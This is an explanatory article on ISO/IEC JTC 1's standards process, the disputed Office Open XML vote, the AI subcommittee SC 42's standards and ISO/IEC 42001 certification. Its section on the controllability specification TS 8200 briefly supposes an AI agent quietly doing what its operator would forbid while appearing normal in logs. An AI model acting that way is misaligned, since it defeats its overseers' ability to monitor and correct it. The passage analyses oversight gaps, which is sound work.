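# ISO/IEC JTC 1: the joint committee behind international AI and IT standards

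## How JTC 1 makes a standard, and the disputed vote on Office Open XML

ISO/IEC JTC 1, short for Joint Technical Committee 1, writes international standards for information technology. A standard is a published document that describes an agreed way of doing something, such as compressing a video or managing the security of a company's data. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The committee's parent organisations are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) in the United States. JTC 1's subcommittee SC 42 writes standards for artificial intelligence under the same rules as the other subcommittees.

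A 1976 agreement gave electrical and electronic engineering to the IEC and all other fields to ISO, and the current edition of their joint rulebook, the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), keeps that division. Computing did not fit neatly into either organisation's field. By the 1980s each had its own computing committee, ISO/TC 97 and IEC/TC 83, which risked producing duplicate or contradictory standards. The two committees merged into JTC 1 in 1987, and an IEC subcommittee, SC 47B, joined later. JTC 1 was to write base standards on which other committees could build more specialised ones.

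ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) lists 47 P-members (participating national bodies, which must vote and contribute) and 58 O-members (observers, which may comment). It also counts more than 4,500 experts and more than 3,600 published standards, with over 500 others in development. JTC 1's subcommittees produced the video format MPEG-4, the database language SQL and the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001.

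### Delegations, experts and the single national vote

JTC 1 has three levels. The top level is the plenary, a meeting of national delegations that mostly decides who should work on what. At the May 2026 plenary in São Paulo, where 25 P-members were listed as present (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026), the delegations ordered a survey on future work and assigned the topic of resource-efficient software to the subcommittee on sustainability and data centres. Below the plenary are more than twenty subcommittees, each with its own field and membership, since a country chooses separately which ones to join. Working groups under the subcommittees draft the standards.

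ANSI holds the secretariat, so it administers the committee and nominates the chair. Phil Wennblom of Intel has chaired JTC 1 since his election in 2017, and Laura Lindsay was chair-elect by May 2026. Both the chair and the secretariat must set their national position aside. The chair has no vote but can judge whether a committee has reached consensus.

National bodies appoint the experts in a working group, but the experts speak for themselves. Voting is by country, with one vote each, so Luxembourg counts for as much as China. If a country has separate member bodies in ISO and the IEC, the two must share a single delegation.

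A national body normally decides its vote through a mirror committee, a group of people from companies, universities, public agencies and sometimes consumer organisations who follow the international work from their own country. They read the draft, collect comments and settle on a position, which the national body submits. The vote doesn't record disagreement, so a committee that is almost evenly split can produce the same "yes" as a unanimous one. The ISO/IEC Directives make the national body responsible for taking account of all relevant interests, and encourage it to abstain if the country has no consensus or no expert input. Each country decides how to weigh those interests. In a mid-2026 notice on projects that several committees share, ISO likewise asked for "a single, consolidated vote" reflecting all relevant stakeholders, and left the consolidation to the countries.

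### From proposal to publication

A single edition of the Directives has governed JTC 1's work since 5 October 2026. Before that, the committee had its own special rules, most recently the *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement* from ISO/IEC (2024). Under the new edition, an ordinary standard proceeds as follows.

A new project starts with a proposal, usually from a national body. P-members have twelve weeks to vote on it, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. Two thirds of those voting must approve, and at least five must also commit to providing experts (four in a committee with 16 or fewer P-members). The second requirement screens out proposals that many countries support but too few are willing to work on. A working group then writes a working draft and revises it until its experts agree.

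The text then goes to the whole committee as a committee draft. National bodies have at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. This is countries' main chance to change the substance, and the committee may circulate a draft several times. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree.

The next stage is the enquiry ballot, a twelve-week vote open to every national body of ISO and the IEC, whether or not it belongs to the committee. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passes but needs changes, the revised text usually faces one more vote, of six weeks, as a final draft. Nobody can alter the technical content after that. The process up to the final vote is limited to 36 months, with one possible extension of up to twelve months, and ISO and the IEC automatically cancel projects that overrun.

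The approval rule is the same for the enquiry ballot and the final vote, and has two parts:

- at least two thirds of the votes cast by P-members must be in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast, by P-members and everyone else together, may be against.

Both calculations exclude abstentions and any "no" vote submitted without technical comments. A national body may not vote "yes" on condition that the draft is changed. If it finds the draft unacceptable as it stands, it must vote "no" and explain why, so a "no" vote can mean anything from outright rejection to a request for changes.

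Consensus is a separate requirement that applies earlier, while the committee is still working on the text. The Directives define it as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, with an "absence of sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides which interests are important and whether opposition is sustained. It must try in good faith to resolve the opposition, but it doesn't have to succeed. Objectors have the right to be heard and to appeal, but they have no veto. Once the text reaches a ballot, the outcome depends on the vote count, and the test of sustained opposition no longer applies.

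An ISO/IEC number does not by itself show that a document is a full International Standard, because JTC 1 also publishes other kinds. A Technical Specification covers a subject still under development. It can contain requirements, and it needs approval from two thirds of the voting P-members but no vote of all national bodies. A Technical Report needs only a simple majority of P-members and may contain only information, not requirements or recommendations. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) meets an urgent need and also requires a simple majority. It lapses after at most six years unless the committee converts it into another kind of document.

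### Bringing in a finished text from outside

Many IT specifications are first developed outside JTC 1, in industry consortia that work faster and usually publish their documents for free. JTC 1 long had two routes for adopting them. On the fast track, a P-member or a closely linked outside organisation could submit an existing standard directly to the enquiry ballot. Ecma International, an industry standards body in Geneva, is one such organisation. The PAS route, which shares its abbreviation with the document type, was for consortia that JTC 1 had approved in advance as submitters. JTC 1 had 18 approved submitters in late 2025, including the World Wide Web Consortium, several of whose web specifications became ISO/IEC standards this way.

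The main difference was that JTC 1 first examined the organisation on the PAS route, while on the fast track the submitter's standing was enough. Either way, the text skipped the working draft and committee draft stages, when other countries would normally have rewritten it.

According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, consortia wanted the ISO/IEC label for the added international acceptance and legitimacy. International standards also have a special legal status under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which makes them a natural choice for a government writing a regulation or a tender.

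### Office Open XML

Office Open XML is the format in which Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint save their files. Microsoft took it to Ecma, which approved it as an Ecma standard in December 2006 and then submitted the draft of about 6,000 pages to JTC 1 on the fast track. A competing format, OpenDocument, had already become an ISO/IEC standard that year by the PAS route. Some governments were beginning to ask for open standards when they bought office software, so Microsoft could lose a good deal of public-sector business.

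EDRi's *OOXML* describes an early opposition campaign around the website noooxml.org and a petition with more than 45,000 signatures. The petition had no formal weight because only national bodies vote. Engineers at Google, a competitor of Microsoft with an obvious interest in the outcome, analysed the specification for the company. They objected that reviewers had too little time for a text of that size, that undocumented features kept other vendors from implementing it, and that it depended on other proprietary Microsoft formats (Google, 2007).

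The five-month ballot closed on 2 September 2007. It was open to national bodies from 104 countries, 41 of them P-members of JTC 1, according to Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007), which reproduces ISO's announcement. The draft failed, but after a meeting on the comments, national bodies had 30 days to reconsider their votes, and by the end of 29 March 2008 it had passed.

| Ballot | P-member votes in favour (at least 66.7% needed) | All votes against (at most 25% allowed) | Result |
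|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 17 of 32 (53%) | 18 of 69 (26%) | Failed both parts |
| March 2008 | 24 of 32 (75%) | 10 of 71 (14%) | Passed both parts |

The percentages are ISO's, taken from eWeek for the 2007 ballot and from ISO (2008) for the 2008 result. The vote counts are the ones usually given, and they match those percentages. Microsoft's *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007) agrees with them, reporting that 51 members, or 74% of the qualified votes, had backed the format, which works out at 69 votes with 18 against. The headline was accurate but did not bear on the outcome, because the 26% against was one vote over the limit.

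In September 2007, P-members, the countries that had committed themselves to taking part in JTC 1, were almost evenly split and cast 15 of the 18 votes against. The other countries voted 34 to 3 in favour. The requirement of two thirds among P-members kept those countries from simply outvoting the P-members. It was by far the harder requirement for Microsoft to meet, since the draft fell five P-member votes short of it.

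Abstentions also affected the result. Nine of the 41 P-members abstained, so only 32 votes counted. If the rule had required two thirds of all P-members, the 24 votes for the draft in March 2008 would have been only 59%, and it would have failed again.

### What happened between the two counts

The ballot had produced some 3,500 comments. Delegations met in Geneva in the last week of February 2008 to address them, under SC 34, the subcommittee for document formats. After duplicates were removed, they had five days to consider about a thousand responses from Ecma. They discussed a minority of these and settled most of the rest on a ballot paper, without debate. Delegations probably could not have formed a considered view on each response. Because of the fast track, the detailed argument over the text that would ordinarily have taken place in the committee stage had to fit into a week.

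The other complaints concerned the national committees. eWeek reported that 23 new companies, all Microsoft partners, joined Sweden's committee before the 2007 vote. Sweden's standards body annulled the committee's decision because one company had voted more than once, and the country abstained. In Norway, the chair of the mirror committee protested in 2008 that the national body had voted yes against the wishes of most of the committee. Some observers also accused Microsoft of encouraging countries to become voting members so they could support the format.

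The Swedish companies did not decide the result, at least in 2007, because their vote was not counted. Norway alone could not have decided it either. If one P-member had voted no instead of yes in 2008, the draft would still have passed with 23 of 32 P-member votes, and it would have taken three such changes to defeat it. A switch from no to yes is not suspicious in itself, because voting no with comments is the normal way to ask for changes. Microsoft said in September 2007 that many of the remaining members had promised their support once their comments had been addressed. The evidence for improper influence on the final outcome is therefore weaker than the evidence that national votes were easy to influence, since joining some mirror committees was cheap and a few new members could change a country's only vote.

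The national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval. The chief executives of ISO and the IEC advised against taking the appeals further, arguing that the process had followed JTC 1's rules and that national bodies were responsible for their own votes. Ecma had also answered every comment. In August 2008 the appeals failed to win enough support on the two organisations' management boards, and ISO and the IEC published the standard, ISO/IEC 29500, that November.

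The chief executives had a reasonable case on procedure, but it did not answer Google's objections, which were about the specification itself. The vote showed that enough countries accepted the document. Whether a competitor can build working software from the text is a technical question, and a ballot settles it only to the extent that the national committees have examined it.

According to ISO (2026), a single Adoption Process replaced both the fast track and the PAS route in October 2026, to make the procedure consistent and reduce duplicated work. ISO does not mention Office Open XML among the reasons, but the new rules are directly relevant to what went wrong. P-members now vote first, over four weeks, on whether to start an adoption, and two thirds must agree. The adoption attempt ends if the enquiry ballot fails, or if it succeeds but the comments call for immediate technical changes.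 In both cases the text can continue only through the ordinary stages, and only if the submitter chose that option at the outset.

Under these rules, the vote of September 2007 would have stopped the fast-track adoption of Office Open XML. The week-long meeting in Geneva, and the 30 days afterwards in which countries could change their votes, would not have taken place. Ecma would have had to let a working group rework the text or else withdraw it. Each country still decides who may join its national committee shortly before a vote.

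## The AI subcommittee SC 42: its creation, its standards and the countries that write them

JTC 1 decided to write its own standards for artificial intelligence rather than start from a finished text, as it had with Office Open XML. At its 2017 plenary in Vladivostok, the national delegations created a subcommittee, SC 42, to write them. They chose an American, Wael William Diab, as its chair. ANSI runs the secretariat, as it does for JTC 1.

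The management boards of ISO and the IEC both had to approve the decision. The IEC's approval covered "societal concerns", but ISO's excluded them from the programme. At its first meeting, in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, SC 42 asked ISO to lift the exclusion. The delegates conceded that the term was very broad and fell partly outside JTC 1's field, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024). ISO agreed to the request, and ratification followed in May 2018. SC 42 has since published an overview of ethical and societal concerns and guidance on assessing how AI systems affect people, both of which it would have had trouble justifying under ISO's original terms.

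SC 42 has five working groups, covering foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases and applications, and computational approaches. Many AI topics fall partly in another committee's field, so SC 42 sets up joint working groups with those committees. The one with SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee, deals with testing. Five others deal with health informatics, functional safety (whether equipment stays safe because its control systems work correctly), natural language processing, conformity assessment and finance. A seventh, on governance, closed in April 2022 after finishing its standard.

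ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the subcommittee had 49 voting members (P-members), 26 observers (O-members) and over 800 experts. It had about 15% more member countries than a year earlier, and slightly more voting members than JTC 1 itself. It had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more. Later figures are partial, but ISO links 59 of the subcommittee's standards to the UN's development goals, so the number published has probably grown by up to half, depending on whether the 59 include drafts. ISO also lists 26 outside organisations with full liaison status, up from 23. These organisations, which include the engineering association IEEE, the UN telecommunications agency ITU and the OECD, can contribute but not vote.

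### What the documents contain

The table sorts SC 42's main documents by the question each one answers. The last column follows their titles and stated scopes.

| Question | Documents | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| What do the terms mean? | ISO/IEC 22989 | Definitions |
| What are the parts of a machine learning system? | ISO/IEC 23053 | Descriptive framework |
| How can an organisation manage AI risks? | ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance |
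| What should its governing body attend to? | ISO/IEC 38507 | Guidance |
| How might a system affect people and society? | ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance |
| Where does bias come from, and how can developers treat it? | TR 24027, TS 12791 | Information; techniques |
| How robust is a neural network? | ISO/IEC 24029 series | Part 1 information; Part 2 a method |
| What can people find out about how a system works? | TS 6254, ISO/IEC 12792 | Guidance; a taxonomy |
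| Is the data good enough? | ISO/IEC 5259 series | Part 3 has requirements; other parts give measures and frameworks |
| Can AI play a part in a safety function? | TR 5469, TS 22440 series | Information; requirements planned for Part 1 of TS 22440 |
| What are the stages of development, and what counts as quality? | ISO/IEC 5338, ISO/IEC 25059 | A set of processes; a quality model |
| How do testers test an AI system? | ISO/IEC 42119 series, with SC 7 | A multi-part series, much of it still planned in 2025 |
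| Can somebody intervene in a running system? | TS 8200 | Requirements and guidance |

Few of these documents set requirements. The best-known ones that do are ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, and ISO/IEC 42006, which governs its auditors. Both apply to organisations. A company can truthfully claim to have followed the risk guidance in ISO/IEC 23894, but an outside auditor has no firm requirement to check that claim against.

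David Filip, who leads SC 42's trustworthiness group, sees the gap too. His *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (2024) lists "verifiable requirements standards" that regulators could use among the key issues. The group had by then published ten documents, but he still counted safety in general and the robustness of AI systems other than neural networks among the outstanding topics.

Functional safety is the clearest case of SC 42 trying to move from publishing information to setting requirements. TR 5469, published in 2024, surveys existing methods. In April 2024 SC 42 split the report's successor, TS 22440, into separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, all due in April 2026. By September 2025 the plan was to hold the ballots within twelve months and publish within three years.

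### Controllability: a worked example

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), addresses an important question in AI safety and takes its definition of control from engineering. Controlling a system means monitoring its output, comparing it with the expected output, and taking corrective action when the two differ. The controller is an authorised human or another external agent, which can be software. Controllers act through control points, which are parts of the system's interface such as a switch or a software function.

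In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. If the software supervising a warehouse robot hands its remote link to a human operator, control passes to her at that moment, even if she sends no command.

An AI system is controllable under TS 8200 if it meets two conditions:

- it can represent its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it;
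- it can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and its state changes as a result.

Both conditions depend on states, so the designers have to divide the system's behaviour into a limited number of them. The robot's states might be waiting, moving, lifting and stopped by a fault. TS 8200 recommends that every state be meaningful for the system's purpose and last long enough for testing. Qualified people should be able to observe each state, for example through logs, and a defined set of operations should lead into it.

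Designers also sort the states into safe and unsafe, and count an uncertain state as unsafe. The worst category is the "out of control state", an unsafe state in which the system can't receive or execute feasible instructions, perhaps because communication has failed. When control is handed over, either side may be unsure what the other is doing. Developers plan for that uncertainty and estimate the time and other resources each transfer will take. The specification also has a scale of controllability levels, procedures for testing whether control works, and separate requirements for systems that continue to learn in use.

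This suits a robot or an industrial process, where engineers can list the states in advance, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model working as an agent. An agent that is quietly doing something its operator would forbid may look the same in the logs as one doing its task properly, at least for a while. The developer chooses the states, and a coarse list such as "running" and "stopped" could come close to meeting both conditions without telling the operator much. Read strictly, the rule on uncertain states would count against such a system, because nobody could confidently call its ordinary operation safe. TS 8200 describes controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight, which seems right, because oversight requires a working stop command as well as someone who knows when to use it.

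Even the word "control" has different meanings across SC 42's documents. In the risk guidance it refers to an organisation's ability to restrict activities that create risk, a meaning TS 8200 has to set aside. A company could have good control in the risk guidance's sense and still own a system that nobody can interrupt.

### Generative AI and the complaint about speed

SC 42 published its vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared. The standard soon needed terms for generative AI, so SC 42 began an amendment to add them. At its April 2024 plenary in Seoul, the delegations gave the project 36 months, with publication due on 26 October 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). These dates imply that the 36 months began in October 2023.

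The twelve-page draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), defines large language models, foundation models, prompts, tokens and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up existing data to improve its answer. It describes AI alignment as the effort to keep a system's use and outcomes in line with human values and expectations. Practitioners would already have known these ideas in 2023.

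The project was ahead of schedule for a time. Its enquiry ballot opened on 25 August 2025, two months before the Seoul plenary's target date for the earlier committee stage, and closed on 17 November. The European version, which went through the ballot in parallel, was then forecast for publication on 17 March 2027. The amendment therefore probably missed its October 2026 deadline, although the international text could appear before the European one. Even if the amendment had met that deadline, an agreed international definition of a large language model would have arrived almost four years after ChatGPT.

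Taking time over a vocabulary can be justified because other standards build on its definitions. TS 8200, for example, takes its concept of controllability from the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989, so a careless definition in that vocabulary would affect other standards too. Filip also reported trouble coordinating terms such as explainability and transparency across projects and working groups. Some delays also allow wider agreement. The trustworthiness group extended the development time for its specification on treating bias to 36 months so that a second ballot could include JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards. That ballot passed with 28 votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, which criticises the slow pace, attributes it to the effort of aligning everybody involved.

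But Filip's report also lists delays that had little to do with consensus. Experts on one part of the robustness series cancelled two meetings because nobody had sent in contributions. Administrative problems delayed the transparency standard by about two months. Between the April and October 2024 plenaries, the robustness project held only two online meetings, while the human oversight project, the busiest in the group, held six. A 36-month project may therefore involve few days of joint work. More expert time would probably shorten some projects without weakening the agreement behind them.

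The same gap is likely to recur with AI agents. In SC 42's business plan of September 2025, the data group proposed to look at data management for agents within a year, but the applications group gave itself up to three years just to identify possible projects on them. Companies were already selling agents at the time.

### Security and privacy: the division with SC 27

SC 42 leaves the security and privacy of AI systems largely to SC 27, the JTC 1 subcommittee that produced ISO/IEC 27001. SC 42's trustworthiness group follows SC 27's projects in these areas instead of starting its own. The two subcommittees have an "enhanced liaison", which is closer than the ordinary exchange of documents but less than a joint working group. SC 42 set up an ad hoc group for this cooperation in October 2019 and has renewed it several times.

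The main result so far is ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, which SC 27 began in 2022 and published on 14 October 2026. It explains how organisations can detect and mitigate attacks specific to AI, such as model theft and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data. It is guidance, so it adds no requirements for an auditor to check. The four-year wait matters more for this standard than for a vocabulary, because attackers can act without agreed terms. SC 27 is also responsible for the companion project on privacy, ISO/IEC 27091.

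The division makes sense because SC 27 has the security experts and many organisations already use its standards, but it splits some problems between the two committees. If an attacker cuts an operator's connection to an AI system, the attack falls in SC 27's field and the resulting loss of control falls under TS 8200, so a developer has to read both committees' documents and fit them together.

### Who holds the influence

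The people who lead the groups and edit the drafts shape a text long before countries vote on it. Diab's term as chair runs to the end of 2027. Below him, SC 42 had appointed convenors to eleven active working groups by September 2025, counting the joint ones:

| Country | Groups with a convenor from SC 42's side |
|---|---|
| Ireland | Foundational standards; trustworthiness; finance |
| Japan | Use cases and applications; health informatics |
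| United States | Data |
| China | Computational approaches |
| United Kingdom | Testing |
| Italy | Functional safety |
| France | Natural language processing |
| Switzerland | Conformity assessment |

Europeans led seven of the eleven groups. The United States had the chair and the secretariat but led only one group, the same number as China. The partner committee's convenor in the finance group, however, was also American.

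China describes its own role as much larger. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that the State Administration for Market Regulation, the government agency in charge of standards, announced the total on 24 November 2026. The agency called 29 of the standards foundational. The other 49 are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and came through 15 technical standards bodies, so the total covers far more than SC 42. Even if all 29 foundational standards belonged to SC 42, they would make up only 29% of the 101 documents the subcommittee had published or was developing in September 2025.

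"Leading" a standard can also mean several things. In 2024 SC 42 proposed a Chinese and an American co-editor for a standard on measuring AI performance, so both countries could fairly claim to lead it. The Chinese agency also says that China developed a guideline on the risks of generative AI jointly with other countries. This is probably the project that, according to Filip's report, came out of a planning exercise in the trustworthiness group. National bodies approved the launch of its formal proposal by 23 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions.

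Some observers regard China's activity as state strategy, and the agency's own account supports them. Fu (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, a Chinese report on the same press conference, describes a shift from "active participation" to leading. The agency organised major companies and research institutes to work on the foundational standards, and it is having Chinese national standards translated for use abroad.

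The United States also has strategic aims. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the State and Commerce departments to use the country's position in standard-setting bodies to counter authoritarian influence, and it named China as the main concern. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, coordinates federal agencies' work on standards and sends experts, but ANSI, a private organisation, casts the American vote. According to Filip, SC 42's trustworthiness group also compared its programme with NIST's risk management framework and proposed new topics to fill the gaps.

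The alternative reading is that China takes part much as other large technology exporters do, and most of the detailed evidence from SC 42 fits this. Fu quotes a Chinese standards official who highlights the example of ISO/IEC 5259-4, a process framework for data quality, which leaves little room for political values. Chinese editors also need votes from other countries at every stage. Both readings can be true, since a government can organise participation for strategic reasons and still send engineers who write ordinary technical documents.

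A better test would be whether a text that favoured Chinese interests was adopted despite other countries' objections. The public record of the Seoul plenary contains no such case. The delegations passed 34 resolutions there, and the only recorded objection was from the United States, which opposed a second ballot on a lightweight AI project with a South Korean editor. That record would not include disputes inside the working groups.

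## ISO/IEC 42001: what the AI management standard requires and what a certificate shows

SC 42 published its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, duties and procedures an organisation uses to decide how to develop or use AI and to check that its staff follow those decisions. An outside auditor can certify an organisation that meets the requirements, and several leading AI developers hold a certificate.

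Any kind of organisation can use the standard. According to SGS's *Certifying the First Legislative Body Worldwide Against ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), Bahrain's Council of Representatives became the first legislature to obtain a certificate. The same requirements have to suit both a parliament that uses AI tools and a company that trains the most capable models, which helps explain why they are so general.

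### The clauses, the cycle and the controls

ISO and the IEC give their management system standards a common structure, with identical clause numbers, titles and core definitions. A company that already manages information security under ISO/IEC 27001 can extend that system to AI instead of building a second one. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and they follow a method that ISO (2023) calls Plan-Do-Check-Act:

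- **Plan (clauses 4–7):** the organisation decides what the system covers, top management adopts an AI policy and assigns duties, and staff assess the risks and arrange resources and training.
- **Do (clause 8):** staff carry out the plans and perform the risk and impact assessments in practice.
- **Check (clause 9):** the organisation measures results, audits itself and reports to top management.
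- **Act (clause 10):** it corrects failures and removes their causes.

Planning includes two separate assessments. The AI risk assessment focuses on what could stop the organisation from meeting its AI objectives. The organisation must first write its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. The AI system impact assessment focuses on people outside the organisation, and ISO/IEC define it as a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies.

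The organisation then chooses controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk, such as a rule for recording where data came from or a human review of certain decisions. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Dialectica's *The Market for AI Governance and ISO 42001 Adoption*, and Annex B explains how to implement them. An organisation doesn't have to use them all, and it can add its own. It writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. A control may not have the intended effect, according to a note in the standard.

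### A worked example

Suppose a firm buys a model that ranks job applicants and wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The firm also has legal duties, because screening applicants is a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*). This example covers only the standard.

The firm first sets its scope, which includes the recruitment department and the ranking model but not the chatbot on its sales website. It records that it is a customer of the model's supplier, because an organisation's role affects which controls apply. It also makes the head of recruitment responsible for the model.

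The firm then sets its risk criteria, which require the shortlisting rate for each sex to be at least 80% of the rate for the other. When tested on past applications, the model shortlists 200 of 1,000 men (20%) and 130 of 1,000 women (13%). The women's rate is 65% of the men's, so the risk is unacceptable. In the impact assessment, the firm also records that rejected applicants lose a chance of income and may never learn that a model ranked them. Staff trace much of the gap to the model marking down applicants with career breaks.

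The firm chooses four controls. The supplier removes career breaks from the ranking, recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked applications, an analyst repeats the test every month, and the firm tells applicants about the model. In the new test the model shortlists 175 of 1,000 women, which brings the ratio to 87.5%. The firm records the controls and its reasons for them in the statement of applicability, which excludes controls on training a model because the supplier does the training.

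Some months later, an internal audit finds that nobody ran the test in March or April, after the analyst left. The firm runs the missing tests, appoints a deputy to prevent another gap, and records both steps.

The outside auditors read these documents, interview recruiters and pick a few months to check. If the ratio fell to 72% in one of those months and nobody acted, they report a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. They do not have to test the model themselves or decide whether 80% was the right figure. If the firm had chosen 60%, the original model would have met the criterion and could have stayed in use unchanged. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no figure of its own, but it requires the firm's AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, including legal ones.

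### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

ISO writes the standard but does not inspect organisations or issue certificates. Private certification bodies do both, and each organisation chooses and pays its own. Accreditation bodies, usually one per country, check the certification bodies. According to DQS, a German certifier with American accreditation, they check for competence, impartiality and consistent auditing practices. Certification bodies can also be accredited abroad. BSI, the British standards and certification company, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from the American, British and Dutch bodies.

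The specific rules for these auditors are in ISO/IEC 42006, ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level;
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
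- ten days of auditing, or three complete management system audits, within the past five years.

The audit team's leader should have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had done so in 2025, so ISO allows three ISO/IEC 27001 audits instead for up to two years after the year of publication. The team as a whole must understand machine learning and the client's field, and be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system.

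ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from advising their clients on AI management or carrying out their internal audits. Before the audit, the client must tell the certifier about anything it will not show, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can do the audit without that material. If it can't, the audit must wait until the client arranges access.

The audit has two stages. According to KPMG (2025), auditors first examine the documentation, then check whether the organisation has put it into practice. Two surveillance audits follow. The trade site AI CERTs reports that certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, and that the organisation must then seek recertification.

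A certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability behind it, and must state that it does not authorise anyone to label products, processes or services. Auditdata (2026), a Danish company's certificate, is an example. It covers the company's use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes under version 02 of its statement, but does not list the controls in that version. The on-site audit ended on 2 April 2026, the decision followed a week later, and the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027.

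### Which AI developers hold certificates

The companies describe their certificates in Anthropic (2025), OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* and several Microsoft pages, including *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*. The date for Google comes from an announcement by its head of risk and compliance, Manfra (2024).

| Developer | Date | Certifier | Scope as the company describes it |
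|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Announced 13 January 2025 | Schellman | "Our AI management system" |
| OpenAI | Not given | Not named | Consumer and business AI products and models, as AI producer and AI provider |
| Google Cloud | Announced 18 December 2024 | Not named | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft (365 Copilot) | March 2025 | Mastermind | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |
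| Microsoft (Azure) | Announced 17 July 2025 | Mastermind | Azure AI Foundry Models, including Azure OpenAI models, and Security Copilot |

The March 2025 date is from Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, was earlier than any of these, announcing its certificate in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. IBM holds a certificate for its Granite models, also from Schellman.

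OpenAI's scope is the broadest, because it includes the models themselves and the company's role in producing them. Google's covers a cloud platform, an office suite and an app, but does not mention the Gemini models themselves or the laboratory that trains them. Anthropic's short description could mean the whole company, but Anthropic lists the certificate in an article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. A developer may also use a new model internally for months before releasing it to customers, and a scope limited to products on sale may not cover that period. A certificate also does not pass to the customer. According to Microsoft, a business that uses Copilot must have its own use assessed separately.

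The AWS, Google and Anthropic certificates and Microsoft's first one all predate ISO/IEC 42006. Certification bodies could already be accredited (the American accreditation body recognised Schellman in 2024), but their auditors did not have to meet the minimum AI experience that ISO/IEC 42006 later set. Later audits in the same cycle may use auditors who meet that minimum.

There is no reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The usual source is the annual ISO Survey, but the 2024 edition, summarised in Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), does not cover the standard, though it reports 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001. NovelVista, a training company, estimates that there were about 350 certified organisations by mid-2026, and ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, says there were fewer than 500 early that year. Both have customers who want certificates, so these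 numbers are rough at best. Far more organisations say they are working towards the standard than are certified. In a BSI survey, 26% said they were taking steps to align with it, but any company can claim alignment without an audit.

No published study appears to have measured whether certification reduces harm from AI, or whether certified organisations manage AI better than similar ones without a certificate. The audit results that companies publish don't answer either question. AWS reported no findings in its November 2025 surveillance audit, Microsoft's 2026 Copilot audit recorded no nonconformities, and IBM had none in a process that took less than three months. These companies may have been well prepared, but companies also have more reason to publicise a clean audit than a bad one, so it is hard to judge from these results how strict the auditors are.

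### What a certificate shows about a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time, and the main safety questions about them are how they could be misused and whether their developers can control them. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy institute, argued in 2026 that the certificate should still be taken seriously because it gives corporate customers evidence that an outsider has examined how the developer manages AI, at a time when governments have struggled to offer much other assurance. The EU has postponed some of its most demanding obligations to 2027 and 2028, while the United States relies on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told her that rigid laws struggle to keep up with the technology, whereas standards had given his company a structure for managing AI risks.

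Certification has modest benefits. A certified developer must name the people responsible for each part of its system, so there is someone to ask after an incident. It must also keep records that an outsider can read. Because the clauses are the same everywhere, a customer in Japan can partly understand a certificate from a British or American auditor, which no national law yet offers.

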